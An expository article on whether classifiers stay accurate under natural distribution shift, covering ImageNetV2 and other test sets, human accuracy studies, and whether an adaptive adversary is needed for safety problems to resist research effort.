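# Robustness to natural distribution shift: a safety problem that resisted effort without an adversary

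## Natural shifts, corruptions and adversarial examples

A machine learning model is robust to natural distribution shift if it stays accurate when the data it meets in use differ, for ordinary reasons, from the data it learned from. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or people may photograph their furniture from an angle that was rare in the training pictures. Researchers have studied the problem mostly on image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. Some researchers hold that safety problems in machine learning stay unsolved because an adversary adapts to every fix. Natural shift bears on this argument because it involves no adversary, yet for years the methods researchers designed against it helped very little.

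### Two kinds of accuracy

Developers train a classifier on a large collection of correctly labelled images, called the training set, by adjusting the model's parameters until its answers agree with the labels. They then measure its accuracy on a test set of images not used in training, because a model could score perfectly on the training images by memorising them.

A test score estimates a model's accuracy on all the images that the source of the test images could have supplied. Statisticians call that source a distribution. The estimate is good if the test images are a random sample from the distribution. With 10,000 images, the margin of error is at most about one percentage point. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on examples that carry the same labels but come from a different source.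 The sampling argument doesn't apply across sources, so a high score on one is compatible with almost any score on another.

A classifier can do well on its test set and still fail on other natural images, because training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that have nothing to do with the object. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows, which tend to be photographed on green pasture. A model may rely on the pasture and be right nearly every time, but fail on a cow on a beach. After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that classifiers of the time associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. Pictures of one swimming alligator were classified as "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". Such shortcuts don't lower accuracy on a test set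 from the same source as the training data, because the same patterns hold there.

### Who or what chooses the test image

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise folding chairs mostly from pictures of chairs standing upright on a floor. It can fail on a chair in at least three ways, which differ in how the difficult image came about.

- **Natural shift.** Somebody photographs a folding chair lying on its side on a bed. Nobody has altered the picture, and the photographer may never have heard of the model. The image is hard only because the people who collected the test pictures went about it differently from the people who collected the training pictures.
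- **Corruption.** A researcher takes an existing photograph of an upright chair and runs it through a program that adds fog. The program applies the same recipe to every image and to every model under test.
- **Adversarial example.** An attacker takes the same photograph and searches for a change to its pixels, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes this particular model answer "piano". Another model may need another change.

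In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) mainly distinguish natural shifts, in which the test set contains only unmodified images, from synthetic shifts, in which someone has altered existing images to test robustness. Corruptions and adversarial examples are both synthetic, but only adversarial examples are found by searching for inputs that make the model fail, and this is the important difference for an argument about adversaries.

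It also shows up in the mathematics. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $D$ for the source of the training data. In-distribution accuracy is the probability that $f(x)=y$ for a pair drawn from $D$. Under natural shift the pair comes from another source, $D'$:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D'}\big[f(x)=y\big]$$

For corruptions the images still come from $D$, but an alteration $c$, picked from a list $C$ without regard to the model, changes each one before the model sees it:

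$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\;\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(c(x))=y\big]$$

An attacker may pick a separate change $\delta$ for each image, up to some size limit $b$, and the model earns credit only if it withstands all of them:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{for every}\ \|\delta\|<b\big]$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, describe corruption robustness as average-case performance and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance. Accuracy under natural shift is also an average, but unlike with corruptions, nobody can write down the shifted distribution $D'$. Researchers who add fog to images know exactly what changed, but they may be unable to tell why accuracy falls on newly collected photographs.

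### The test sets

Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs. Its standard version has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, and 50,000 validation images that researchers in practice treat as the test set. CIFAR-10 is a smaller benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Researchers have built many other test sets for models trained on these two, and the WILDS collection extends the idea to data from practical applications.

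| Test set | How its makers built it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 new photographs from a repeat of ImageNet's own collection procedure | Natural shift: small, unintended differences in collection |
| ObjectNet | Crowd-sourced photographs with controls on background, rotation and viewpoint; 113 classes overlap with ImageNet | Natural shift: unusual poses and settings |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes | Natural shift: change of style and texture |
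| ImageNet-Sketch | Over 50,000 hand-drawn sketches covering all ImageNet classes | Natural shift: recognition from line drawings |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 classes, kept because a fixed model got them wrong | Unmodified images after selection against a model |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet validation images under 15 alterations, each at 5 severities | Corruption: noise, blur, weather, digital artefacts |
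| CIFAR-10.1 | 2,000 images from a repeat of CIFAR-10's collection procedure | Natural shift: small, unintended differences in collection |
| CIFAR-10.2 | A second, separate reconstruction of CIFAR-10 | Natural shift: whether the CIFAR-10.1 result recurs |
| WILDS | Photographs, tissue slides, text and other data, split by hospital, place, time or similar source | Natural shift: change of institution, location or period |

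The natural shifts in the table vary widely in size. The makers of ImageNetV2 tried to change nothing, while ObjectNet's controls deliberately break the usual link between an object and its surroundings, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes. ImageNet-R goes further. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) points out that ImageNet's annotators were told to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings", so ImageNet-R consists of the kinds of images that the training set left out. Its results are not independent of those on ImageNet-Sketch, since sketches are in effect one of the styles that ImageNet-R covers, as *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) notes.

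ImageNet-A does not fit neatly among natural shifts, corruptions and adversarial examples. It contains unaltered pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, chosen because ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, mislabelled them. For dragonflies, the selection began with 81,413 images. Removing those that ResNet-50 labelled correctly left 8,925, a further step to vary the kinds of error left 1,452, and 80 of those were picked by hand. The selection used one fixed model and was not repeated against an improved one.

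ImageNet-C is the standard test for corruptions. Its fifteen main corruptions include motion blur, frost and the blocky artefacts of heavy JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich also designed one extra for each of its four categories, for a total of nineteen. These older benchmarks are still used, for example in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which evaluates models on ImageNet-R and all nineteen corruptions in ImageNet-C.

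### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

ImageNetV2 was originally built to check whether models had overfit to their benchmarks, rather than to measure robustness. By the late 2010s, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning models against the same few test sets, so the reported scores might have reflected tuning to those particular images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as its documentation allowed.

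Almost all of ImageNet's validation images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and so did the new ones. The team searched photographs from the year after ImageNet's final public release in July 2012 for each class's name and synonyms, and widened the search when a class had too few images. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might have relied on a model trained on ImageNet. The search produced 208,145 candidate images.

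Many of the candidate images did not show the object. ImageNet's makers had dealt with this by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the new team did the same with nearly identical instructions. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and ticked those that belonged to the class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. Each grid also contained at least six images from the old validation set, so the team could measure how often the same workers ticked the originals. After removing near-duplicates, the team drew ten new images per class so that the spread of selection frequencies in each class matched that of the old set, then checked the result by hand. The average selection frequency was 0.73 in the new set and 0.71 in the old.

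On this close copy, the classifiers' accuracy fell by between 11 and 14 percentage points. AlexNet, the network that brought deep learning to prominence in 2012, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent, and the best model from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. In top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses, the best model lost 6 points, equivalent to roughly five years of progress.

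Recht and colleagues considered three causes of the drop in accuracy. Chance could not explain it, since random variation in a test set of 10,000 images changes a score by about one percentage point. Later, more accurate models lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas adaptation to the old test images should have hurt them most, because they came out of more rounds of tuning. Accuracy on the new set also followed accuracy on the old one in nearly a straight line. The team conceded that adaptation could still have imposed the same penalty on every model. They thought the most likely cause was a difference between the new and old images that their matching had missed.

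How little it takes became clear when they drew two other test sets from the same pool of candidates. One admitted only images that at least 70 percent of workers had ticked, and on it the average loss shrank to 3.2 points. The other took the ten most-ticked images in each class, and on that one the models did 2.1 points better than on the original. All three sets had correct labels. Yet the choice among them moved the average score by about 14 points, as much as separated the weakest from the strongest of the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. (Other researchers later traced much of the original drop to a statistical bias in the matching of selection frequencies.)

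CIFAR-10 gave a similar result. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) reported accuracy drops of 4 to 10 percentage points for a range of deep learning models. The 2019 comparison, which also covered older methods, put the range at 3 to 15. The new images were hard to tell from the old. The best network the team trained to identify which test set an image came from was right 53.1 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

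### People on the same images

A drop in accuracy does not by itself show that the models are at fault. The new pictures may have been blurrier, shown several objects at once, or carried more wrong labels, any of which would have made the test harder for every classifier. Testing people on both the old and new test sets can show whether this happened, because people do not share the models' weaknesses.

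Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, did this with five people over a year. It took that long because ImageNet is awkward for people to label. Few could list its 1,000 classes, which include 118 breeds of dog. All five practised on validation images that the final test would not use, and they wrote a guide to the distinctions they found difficult. Each then labelled 2,000 images in shuffled order, 1,000 from each set.

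The standard scoring also had to be corrected, because ImageNet gives every image only one label. A picture of a desk may show a laptop, a mouse and a mug, all of which are ImageNet classes. So three of the labellers had earlier reviewed every answer that 72 models gave on some 40,000 images and marked the acceptable ones. The resulting metric, multi-label accuracy, counts any of an image's correct labels as a right answer.

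By that measure, ResNet-50 scored 84.2 percent on the original images and 75.7 percent on ImageNetV2. The strongest model, which was first trained on a billion Instagram pictures, fell from 95.5 to 89.6 percent. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points, so single-label scoring accounts for only part of the 11 to 14 point drop in the 2019 report. Four of the five people scored 0.7 to 0.9 points lower on ImageNetV2, and the fifth scored half a point higher.

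The models lost accuracy on the new images, but people hardly did. If the images had been mislabelled or unreadable, people would have done worse too. The images therefore still contain what a viewer needs to name the object, and the models were failing to use it. Taori and colleagues use the same reasoning to choose their test sets. Where people have thoroughly checked the labels, an ideal classifier should show no substantial gap in accuracy between the old images and the new, so whatever gap remains is due to the model.

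One weakness of the study is that all five labellers were co-authors, and three had seen the test images and their labels during the earlier annotation. Those three waited six months before training for the test, and the two labellers who had seen none of the images show the same pattern (95.7 to 94.8 percent, and 97.3 to 96.5), so memory is unlikely to explain the result. With 1,000 images per set, each score is uncertain by a point or two, which is enough to hide a small drop in human accuracy but unlikely to hide one as large as the models'. A rougher trial on CIFAR-10 supports the same conclusion. Recht and colleagues gave nine graduate students the images that were hardest for models in the old and new test sets, and the students scored on average 0.8 percentage points higher on the new ones.

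People come to the task after a lifetime of seeing chairs and dogs from every side. Shankar and colleagues say their result proves that classifiers with equal accuracy on both sets exist, but it does not show that any training method could produce one from ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures alone.

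## The adversarial explanation and the argument against it

A classifier that does equally well on old and new photographs is possible in principle, but for years researchers could not train one on ImageNet. One explanation for why safety problems stall comes from computer security, where an opponent looks for a way around each fix. This explanation is most persuasive for adversarial examples.

### Why the defender is at a disadvantage

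An attacker needs only one input that the model gets wrong, while a defender needs the model to get every input right. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, give this as one reason why adversarial examples are hard to defend against. Most models work very well, but only on a small fraction of the inputs they could be given.

The number of possible inputs is enormous even for tiny pictures. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255 (32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each). Researchers decide in advance how an attacker may change these numbers, and call these rules a threat model. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) gives a simple example in which no number may change by more than 8. That still allows up to $17^{3072}$ versions of a single picture,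 a number with almost 3,800 digits, and the model has to label all of them correctly.

Random testing is unlikely to reveal very rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion. Such a system is nearly perfect in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds the failing input can use it every time.

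The attacker also moves last. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defender has completely specified the defence, knowing how it works and limited only by the threat model. Some invented numbers show how much the order of moves can matter. Suppose there are two defences and two attacks, and the model's accuracy depends on the pairing:

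| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Defence 2 | 10% | 90% |

If the attacker has to commit first, the defender picks the matching defence and keeps 90 percent accuracy. If the defender commits first, the attacker picks the other attack, and accuracy is 10 percent whichever defence it was. In general, if $A(d,a)$ is the model's accuracy with defence $d$ under attack $a$, then

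$$\max_d\,\min_a A(d,a)\;\le\;\min_a\,\max_d A(d,a)$$

The left side is the best result the defender can secure when the attacker moves last, and the right side is the best when the attacker moves first. So moving last never hurts the attacker and may help a lot.

If a system switches between the two defences at random, an attacker who can keep trying will eventually face the weaker one. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, report that randomised defences can be less secure in deployment than their deterministic counterparts, and advise against randomness, where possible, in defences whose workings the attacker knows.

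Publishing a defence therefore gives attackers information they can use to get around it. Goodfellow and Papernot compare the result to a game of whack-a-mole, in which each defence closes some vulnerabilities and leaves others open. A model trained to withstand one kind of adversarial example that takes little computation to produce usually still fails on a kind that takes more. Quintin Pope writes in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that a security measure that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none of them, once attackers have adapted. A new hospital scanner, by contrast, produces the same images whatever the developers have done to their classifier, so a method that works on those images this year should also work on them next year.

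### The record of defences

Researchers have put a great deal of work into adversarial examples. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking defences, counted more than 1,000 papers on the subject in the November 2019 version of his reading list for newcomers (Carlini, 2018). His full list, which stopped updating in September 2025, has 13,697 entries according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announces a continuation. The list includes attacks and analyses as well as defences, so its length overstates the work on fixes. But in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) estimated that each of the three main machine learning conferences had just received between 50 and 100 papers on defences.

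Few defences against adversarial examples held up. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect. Carlini and three co-authors then spent two months on thirteen defences from the preceding two years, chosen because they looked interesting, and broke all thirteen. Ten of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive attack on their own defence, so the failures were not simply due to a lack of testing. By May 2024, Carlini had broken over 30 published defences and about a dozen unpublished ones, according to his own tally in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024).

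A "broken" defence may have worked until an attacker found a way round it, or it may never have worked, and a better test exposed this. Carlini's account of the thirteen defences suggests that they had been badly tested. They failed in much the same way as defences that he and two colleagues had examined in 2018, most of which made harmful alterations harder to find without making the model more robust. Goodfellow and Papernot had already explained in 2017 that a defence can give an attacker fewer clues about a model's weaknesses without removing them.

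In such cases the errors were in the model all along, so the adversary has not undone a fix. The attacker moving last explains why defences looked good and then failed, but not why the errors were there. The large number of inputs the model has to get right seems a better explanation for the errors.

Carlini's talk to AI alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, points to the same conclusion. He shows the best accuracy that any model had reached on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks released in 2020. That accuracy rose steadily until 2020, then levelled off over the next four years. Progress slowed even though nobody redesigns AutoAttack to suit each new defence, although it does search for new alterations for every model and image. Carlini suggests that the task may have been too hard, since its rules let the attacker know everything about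 the model and alter any pixel. He judges that more than nine thousand papers in ten years have made very limited progress on it.

Rando and colleagues reached a similar verdict in 2025. They call robustness to small alterations a "toy" problem and consider it largely unsolved after a decade. Much of the field has since moved to language models, and they argue that it is harder there to define a successful attack or limit what the attacker may do. Programs could reliably find the worst alterations for an image classifier, but people working by hand still find better attacks on language models than programs do, so a defender has no dependable way to check whether a defence works. They accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but they think this may reflect progress against average-case failures and that worst-case security has barely improved.

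### Necessary, sufficient or contributing

Say that a problem resists effort if serious work over several years leaves it largely unsolved. The adversarial explanation could then be any of these claims:

- An adversary is *necessary* for resistance: only problems with an adaptive adversary resist effort.
- An adversary is *sufficient* for resistance: every problem with an adaptive adversary resists effort.
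- An adversary *contributes* to resistance: it makes a problem harder, alongside other causes.

Pope comes closest to saying that an adversary is necessary. He argues that training an AI system to have good values is unlike computer security, because usually no intelligence is looking for flaws in the training method. A technique that worked 99 percent of the time would therefore keep working. He adds that adversaries appear after deployment, when some users try to make a model misbehave.

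Pope's argument is about what happens to a good technique after someone finds it. It doesn't imply that good techniques are easy to find when there is no adversary, which would have to be true if only adversarial problems resisted effort. Natural shift doesn't contradict his claim, because most robustness methods helped little from the start rather than working for a while and then failing.

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that many alignment thinkers reason the same way. They doubt that alignment needs a "security mindset", the habit of assuming that someone will look for every flaw, because alignment has no adversary. The essay replies that optimisation can break things without an enemy. Evolution, for example, upsets people's plans without any awareness of them. On this view, what matters is whether the designers' assumptions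 about a learning system are true. This is an argument against treating an adversary as necessary, though the essay is mainly about future systems far more capable than image classifiers.

In his talk, Carlini comes closest to claiming that an adversary is sufficient to make a problem resist effort. He advises alignment researchers to avoid any problem that contains the adversarial example problem, "because if it is, you're going to lose". His warning covers one very hard problem and whatever includes it, not every adversarial problem.

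Goodfellow and Papernot give counterexamples to the general claim. In cryptography the defender seems to have the advantage, because people can send messages that an attacker cannot decrypt, given reasonable assumptions such as that the software implements the algorithm correctly. Another example is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a randomised calculation on personal data does not expose the individuals in it. The guarantee assumes nothing about what the attacker knows or can do, so it also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. In both cases the defender has an argument that covers all the permitted attacks, so the attacker gains little by moving last. As Rando and colleagues note, researchers have also devised certified defences against small alterations to images, although the problem as a whole remains largely unsolved.

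An adversary's advantage also depends on what the attacker can do. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, suggest that defending a system may be practical if outsiders can query it only a limited number of times. Defenders can also sometimes respond after an attack. According to Rando and colleagues, developers of language models that the public can use only online often patch them as soon as somebody reports a new attack.

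Most of these writers say things consistent with the more modest view that an adversary is one contributor among several. Carlini said in 2020 that conferences kept accepting broken defences because testing a defence properly is difficult, there are too few qualified reviewers, and researchers have little reason to attack their own work, since a defence they had broken themselves would be hard to publish. The shortage of reviewers and the weak incentives could hold back any field, even one without an adversary.

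*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Carlini co-wrote, goes further and lists adversaries and rare events as separate robustness problems. Its example of a rare event is an unusual stop sign, which may be tilted or partly hidden, or may be one that a driver should ignore because it is printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues called such driving situations, which arise without anyone attacking the car, a "decades-long challenge" that massive datasets had not solved. Goodfellow and Papernot speculate that if defending something means keeping disorder below a threshold, the laws of physics mean the defender must eventually lose, even without an adversary. Researchers who study adversaries evidently think that other problems can be hard too.

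### The argument from natural shift

Natural shift can still be a direct test of whether an adversary is necessary. The argument below is a reconstruction, and none of the writers above states it in this form.

1. Natural distribution shift involves no adaptive adversary.
2. Researchers made a serious effort to solve it.
3. It resisted that effort.
4. If an adversary were necessary for resistance, a problem without one would not have resisted a serious effort.

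Therefore, an adversary is not necessary for resistance.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 4 only states what "necessary" means, so anyone who maintains that only adversarial problems resist effort has to reject one of the other three.

Rejecting premise 1 would mean finding an adaptive adversary somewhere in the making of the test sets. That adversary need not be malicious, so the absence of criminals does not establish the premise. Carlini remarks in his talk that nobody is going to turn cats into guacamole, a reference to a well-known altered photograph, and in most research on defences the attacker is another researcher. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) criticises this, and asks researchers who present their work as security to describe at least one realistic situation with a motivated attacker. Better evidence for premise 1 is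 that ImageNetV2 was made by repeating an old collection procedure, and its photographs were not chosen to defeat anyone's robustness method.

Someone could instead reject premise 2 by arguing that natural shift received far less attention than adversarial examples and that more work would have solved the problem. They could also challenge premise 3, because later models, trained on broad web data, did much better on several of the test sets.

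A defender of the adversarial explanation could also retreat to a weaker claim, that an adversary is necessary for *lasting* resistance. Problems without an adversary may then go unsolved for years but will eventually be solved, so a few years of resistance from natural shift would not refute the claim. But the claim would need a time limit, because otherwise its defender could always say that an unsolved problem needs more time.

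Even if all its premises are true, the argument leaves the other two claims standing. Write $R(p)$ for "problem $p$ resisted serious effort" and $V(p)$ for "problem $p$ has an adaptive adversary". Necessity and sufficiency then run in opposite directions:

$$\text{necessary: } R(p)\Rightarrow V(p)\qquad\qquad \text{sufficient: } V(p)\Rightarrow R(p)$$

According to the premises, $R$ is true and $V$ is false for natural shift, which contradicts the formula on the left. The formula on the right applies only to problems with an adversary, so natural shift cannot be a counterexample to it. Only an adversarial problem that people solved could be one, which is why cryptography and differential privacy are relevant to that formula.

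For a different reason, the argument also does not refute the claim that an adversary contributes to the difficulty. Smoking is a major cause of lung cancer even though some people who have never smoked get the disease. Similarly, adversaries may account for much of the difficulty of adversarial examples even if natural shift is difficult for other reasons.

### What one case can do to a claim about frequency

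A more cautious version of the explanation is statistical: adversarial problems resist effort more often than others do. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, is close to it in spirit. It raises the possibility that robustness in the worst case will continue to lag behind what systems can do on average. In symbols, the statistical claim is

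$$\Pr(R\mid V)\;>\;\Pr(R\mid \text{not }V)$$

A single problem that resisted effort without an adversary shows that this can happen, but not that it is as likely, or even nearly as likely, as when there is an adversary.

How far one case should move an estimate depends on how many others are already known. Suppose somebody starts with no idea how often non-adversarial problems resist effort, treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. This person then learns of ten such problems, one of which resisted. The standard estimate of the rate is $(1+1)/(10+2)$, or about 17 percent. Adding natural shift as an eleventh problem that resisted raises it to $(2+1)/(11+2)$, about 23 percent. If nine out of ten adversarial problems had resisted, the same formula would give 83 percent for them, and the gap would still be wide. (All of these counts are invented.)

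Even that small change gives natural shift too much weight, because the formula applies only when problems are sampled regardless of whether they resisted effort, and natural shift was chosen because it did. This doesn't weaken an argument against a universal claim, since one genuine exception is enough however it was found. But because natural shift was chosen for its outcome, it is poor evidence of how common that outcome is.

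A proper estimate would need a list of safety problems chosen without regard to whether researchers had solved them, and a rule for counting them. For example, Rando and colleagues discuss six areas of adversarial research on language models, including attacks that get a model to produce harmful text and attacks that tamper with its training data. These could count as six resistant problems, but they involve the same kind of model and share several difficulties, so they are far from six independent pieces of evidence.

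Comparing cases within a single problem avoids some of this. One can keep the model and the original images fixed and change only the process that alters each image. Corruptions and adversarial examples roughly allow that comparison, since both start from existing photographs.

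## What makes a shift non-adversarial

The argument from natural shift starts from the premise that such a shift involves no adaptive adversary. An adversary need not be malicious, so examining motives cannot test this premise.

A shift is non-adversarial towards a classifier if the people or events that produced it would have produced the same shift for any other classifier. A hospital's new scanner causes a non-adversarial shift if the hospital would have bought it whatever software its radiologists used. A search for harmful pixel changes causes an adversarial one, because a different classifier would have led to different changes. The criterion concerns only how a shift came about, so a non-adversarial shift can still do more damage than an attack.

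### What independence is worth

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, describe a simple mathematical model in which one can calculate how much this independence matters. An image is a list $x$ of $d$ numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$. Images of class $+1$ scatter around an average image $\mu$, and images of class $-1$ scatter around its negative, $-\mu$. The scatter follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction:

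$$x\mid y\;\sim\;\mathcal N(y\mu,\;\sigma^2 I)$$

A shift replaces $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with

$$\mu'=\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta,\qquad \sigma'=\gamma\sigma$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, the two classes move closer together, and if $\gamma$ is above 1, the images become noisier. Either change makes the task harder for every classifier. The unit vector $\Delta$ is the direction in which the class averages move, and $\beta$ is how far they move. Miller and colleagues chose $\Delta$ at random, with all directions equally likely.

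A linear classifier gives each of the $d$ numbers a weight, adds up the weighted numbers, and answers $+1$ if the total is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. Write $\theta$ for the list of weights. The total is then $\theta^\top x$, and the answer is right when $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive. On the original images this quantity follows a bell curve with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|\theta\|$, so the in-distribution accuracy is

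$$\mathrm{acc}_D=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. The inverse function, $\Phi^{-1}$, turns an accuracy back into a position on the curve, which statisticians call its value on the probit scale. An accuracy of 50 percent sits at 0 on this scale, 84.1 percent at 1 and 97.7 percent at 2. The scale stretches the region near 100 percent, where a single percentage point is a large share of the remaining errors.

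To find the accuracy after the shift, one puts $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ in place of $\mu$ and $\sigma$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The multiplier $\alpha/\gamma$ is the same for every linear classifier. Classifiers differ only in $\theta^\top\Delta/\|\theta\|$, the cosine of the angle between the weights and the direction of the shift. This cosine ranges from $-1$, when the shift pushes images directly towards the wrong answer, to $+1$, when it pushes them directly towards the right answer.

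If $\Delta$ is random and independent of $\theta$, this cosine behaves like one coordinate of a random point on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$, and a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt d$ in size. A standard bound puts the chance that it exceeds $z$ in size at no more than $2e^{-dz^2/2}$. Setting this chance equal to $\delta$ and solving for $z$ gives Theorem 1 of Miller and colleagues. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

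$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D)\right|\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

On the probit scale, a classifier's accuracy after the shift is almost exactly $\alpha/\gamma$ times its accuracy before. The approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows. Miller and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for the nearly straight lines in real accuracy data.

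### The same shift with an opponent

For example, suppose $\alpha=0.7$, $\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=1$, $\sigma=1$ and $d=100{,}000$, roughly the number of values in a colour image of 180 by 180 pixels. A classifier with 95 percent accuracy sits at 1.645 on the probit scale. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.151, which corresponds to 87.5 percent accuracy. The random direction of the shift typically adds or subtracts about $0.5/\sqrt{100{,}000}$, or 0.0016. With 95 percent probability, it changes the probit value by at most 0.0043, or about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

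An opponent who knows the weights would do the most harm by choosing $\Delta=-\theta/\|\theta\|$, which makes the cosine $-1$ and subtracts the full 0.5. That leaves 0.651, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 74 percent.

| Accuracy before the shift | After, with $\Delta$ random | After, with $\Delta$ chosen by an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.5% | 65.4% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 74.3% |
| 99% | 94.8% | 87.0% |

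In both cases the class averages move by the same distance, and the classes draw together by the same amount. Only the choice of direction differs, and it makes the last term of the formula larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$, about 316. (With $\sigma=1$, a classifier can reach 99 percent only if $\mu$ has a length of at least 2.33, so the last row assumes classes at least that far apart.)

The opponent's shift has a length of only 0.5, while the noise in a single image has a length of about 316. Adversarial examples work the same way. To fool a linear classifier with a change of fixed size, an attacker should push every image directly against the weights, so moving the whole class this way is the same as attacking each image separately. Miller and colleagues note that their model with an opponent is identical to one that other researchers had already used to study adversarial examples.

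Their simulation used the same $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $d$ but a $\mu$ of length 1 and much less noise, with $\sigma$ about 0.03. Dividing by a smaller $\sigma$ makes the direction of the shift matter more. Their adversary targeted one classifier and used only 3 percent of the permitted distance. This subtracted 0.47 on the probit scale, nearly the same as in the worked example, and the straight-line pattern broke down, most of all for the targeted classifier. At full distance, that classifier would have misclassified practically every image.

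The accuracy of real classifiers also becomes hard to predict when an attacker chooses the images. Miller and colleagues noted in 2021 that a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand attacks could keep about 65 percent accuracy under a common type of attack, while ordinary networks kept 0 to 10 percent. Yet the attack-trained network scored 91 percent on unaltered images, which many ordinary networks matched or exceeded.

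### Nobody can aim, and nobody can prepare

Theorem 1 covers every linear classifier whose weights are independent of $\Delta$, no matter how cleverly it was trained. Replacing $\log(2/\delta)$ with $\log(2N/\delta)$ extends it to $N$ classifiers at once. For a thousand classifiers and the numbers above, the bound rises only from 0.0043 to 0.0073, so with 95 percent probability, every classifier's accuracy is within 0.3 percentage points of the formula's prediction.

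So if the developers know nothing about $\Delta$, they cannot prepare for it, and they can improve the score after the shift only by improving the score before it. The fall from 95 to 87.5 percent comes from $\alpha$, and a new training method cannot prevent it. In this model, every robustness method fails even though the shift has no adversary. The adversarial explanation rules out this possibility because it assumes that such a failure requires an adversary.

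The model is far simpler than real photographs, and the result depends on its assumptions. In the simulation, two kinds of non-linear classifier (nearest neighbours and random forests) followed the same line, although the theorem does not cover them. But the pattern breaks down, even without an adversary, if the original noise is larger in some directions than in others and the shift only adds the same amount of noise in every direction. In that case, a common penalty on large weights becomes an effective robustness method. A departure from the line therefore does not prove that somebody targeted the classifier.

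The assumption that all directions are equally likely is also doubtful. A photographer who takes pictures of cows on a beach removes the green background that many classifiers rely on, without using any information about those classifiers. This shift meets the criterion, but its direction is far from random relative to the classifiers. Independence rules out deliberate targeting, but it makes the damage small and predictable only if the direction is also spread over very many possibilities.

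### When the training data contain hints

The theorem assumes that the shift and the classifier are statistically independent, so it doesn't apply if somebody chooses the shift with the classifier in mind or if the classifier's weights reflect information about the shift. Miller and colleagues remark that pretraining data from another source could contain such information, in which case the model may lie above the line.

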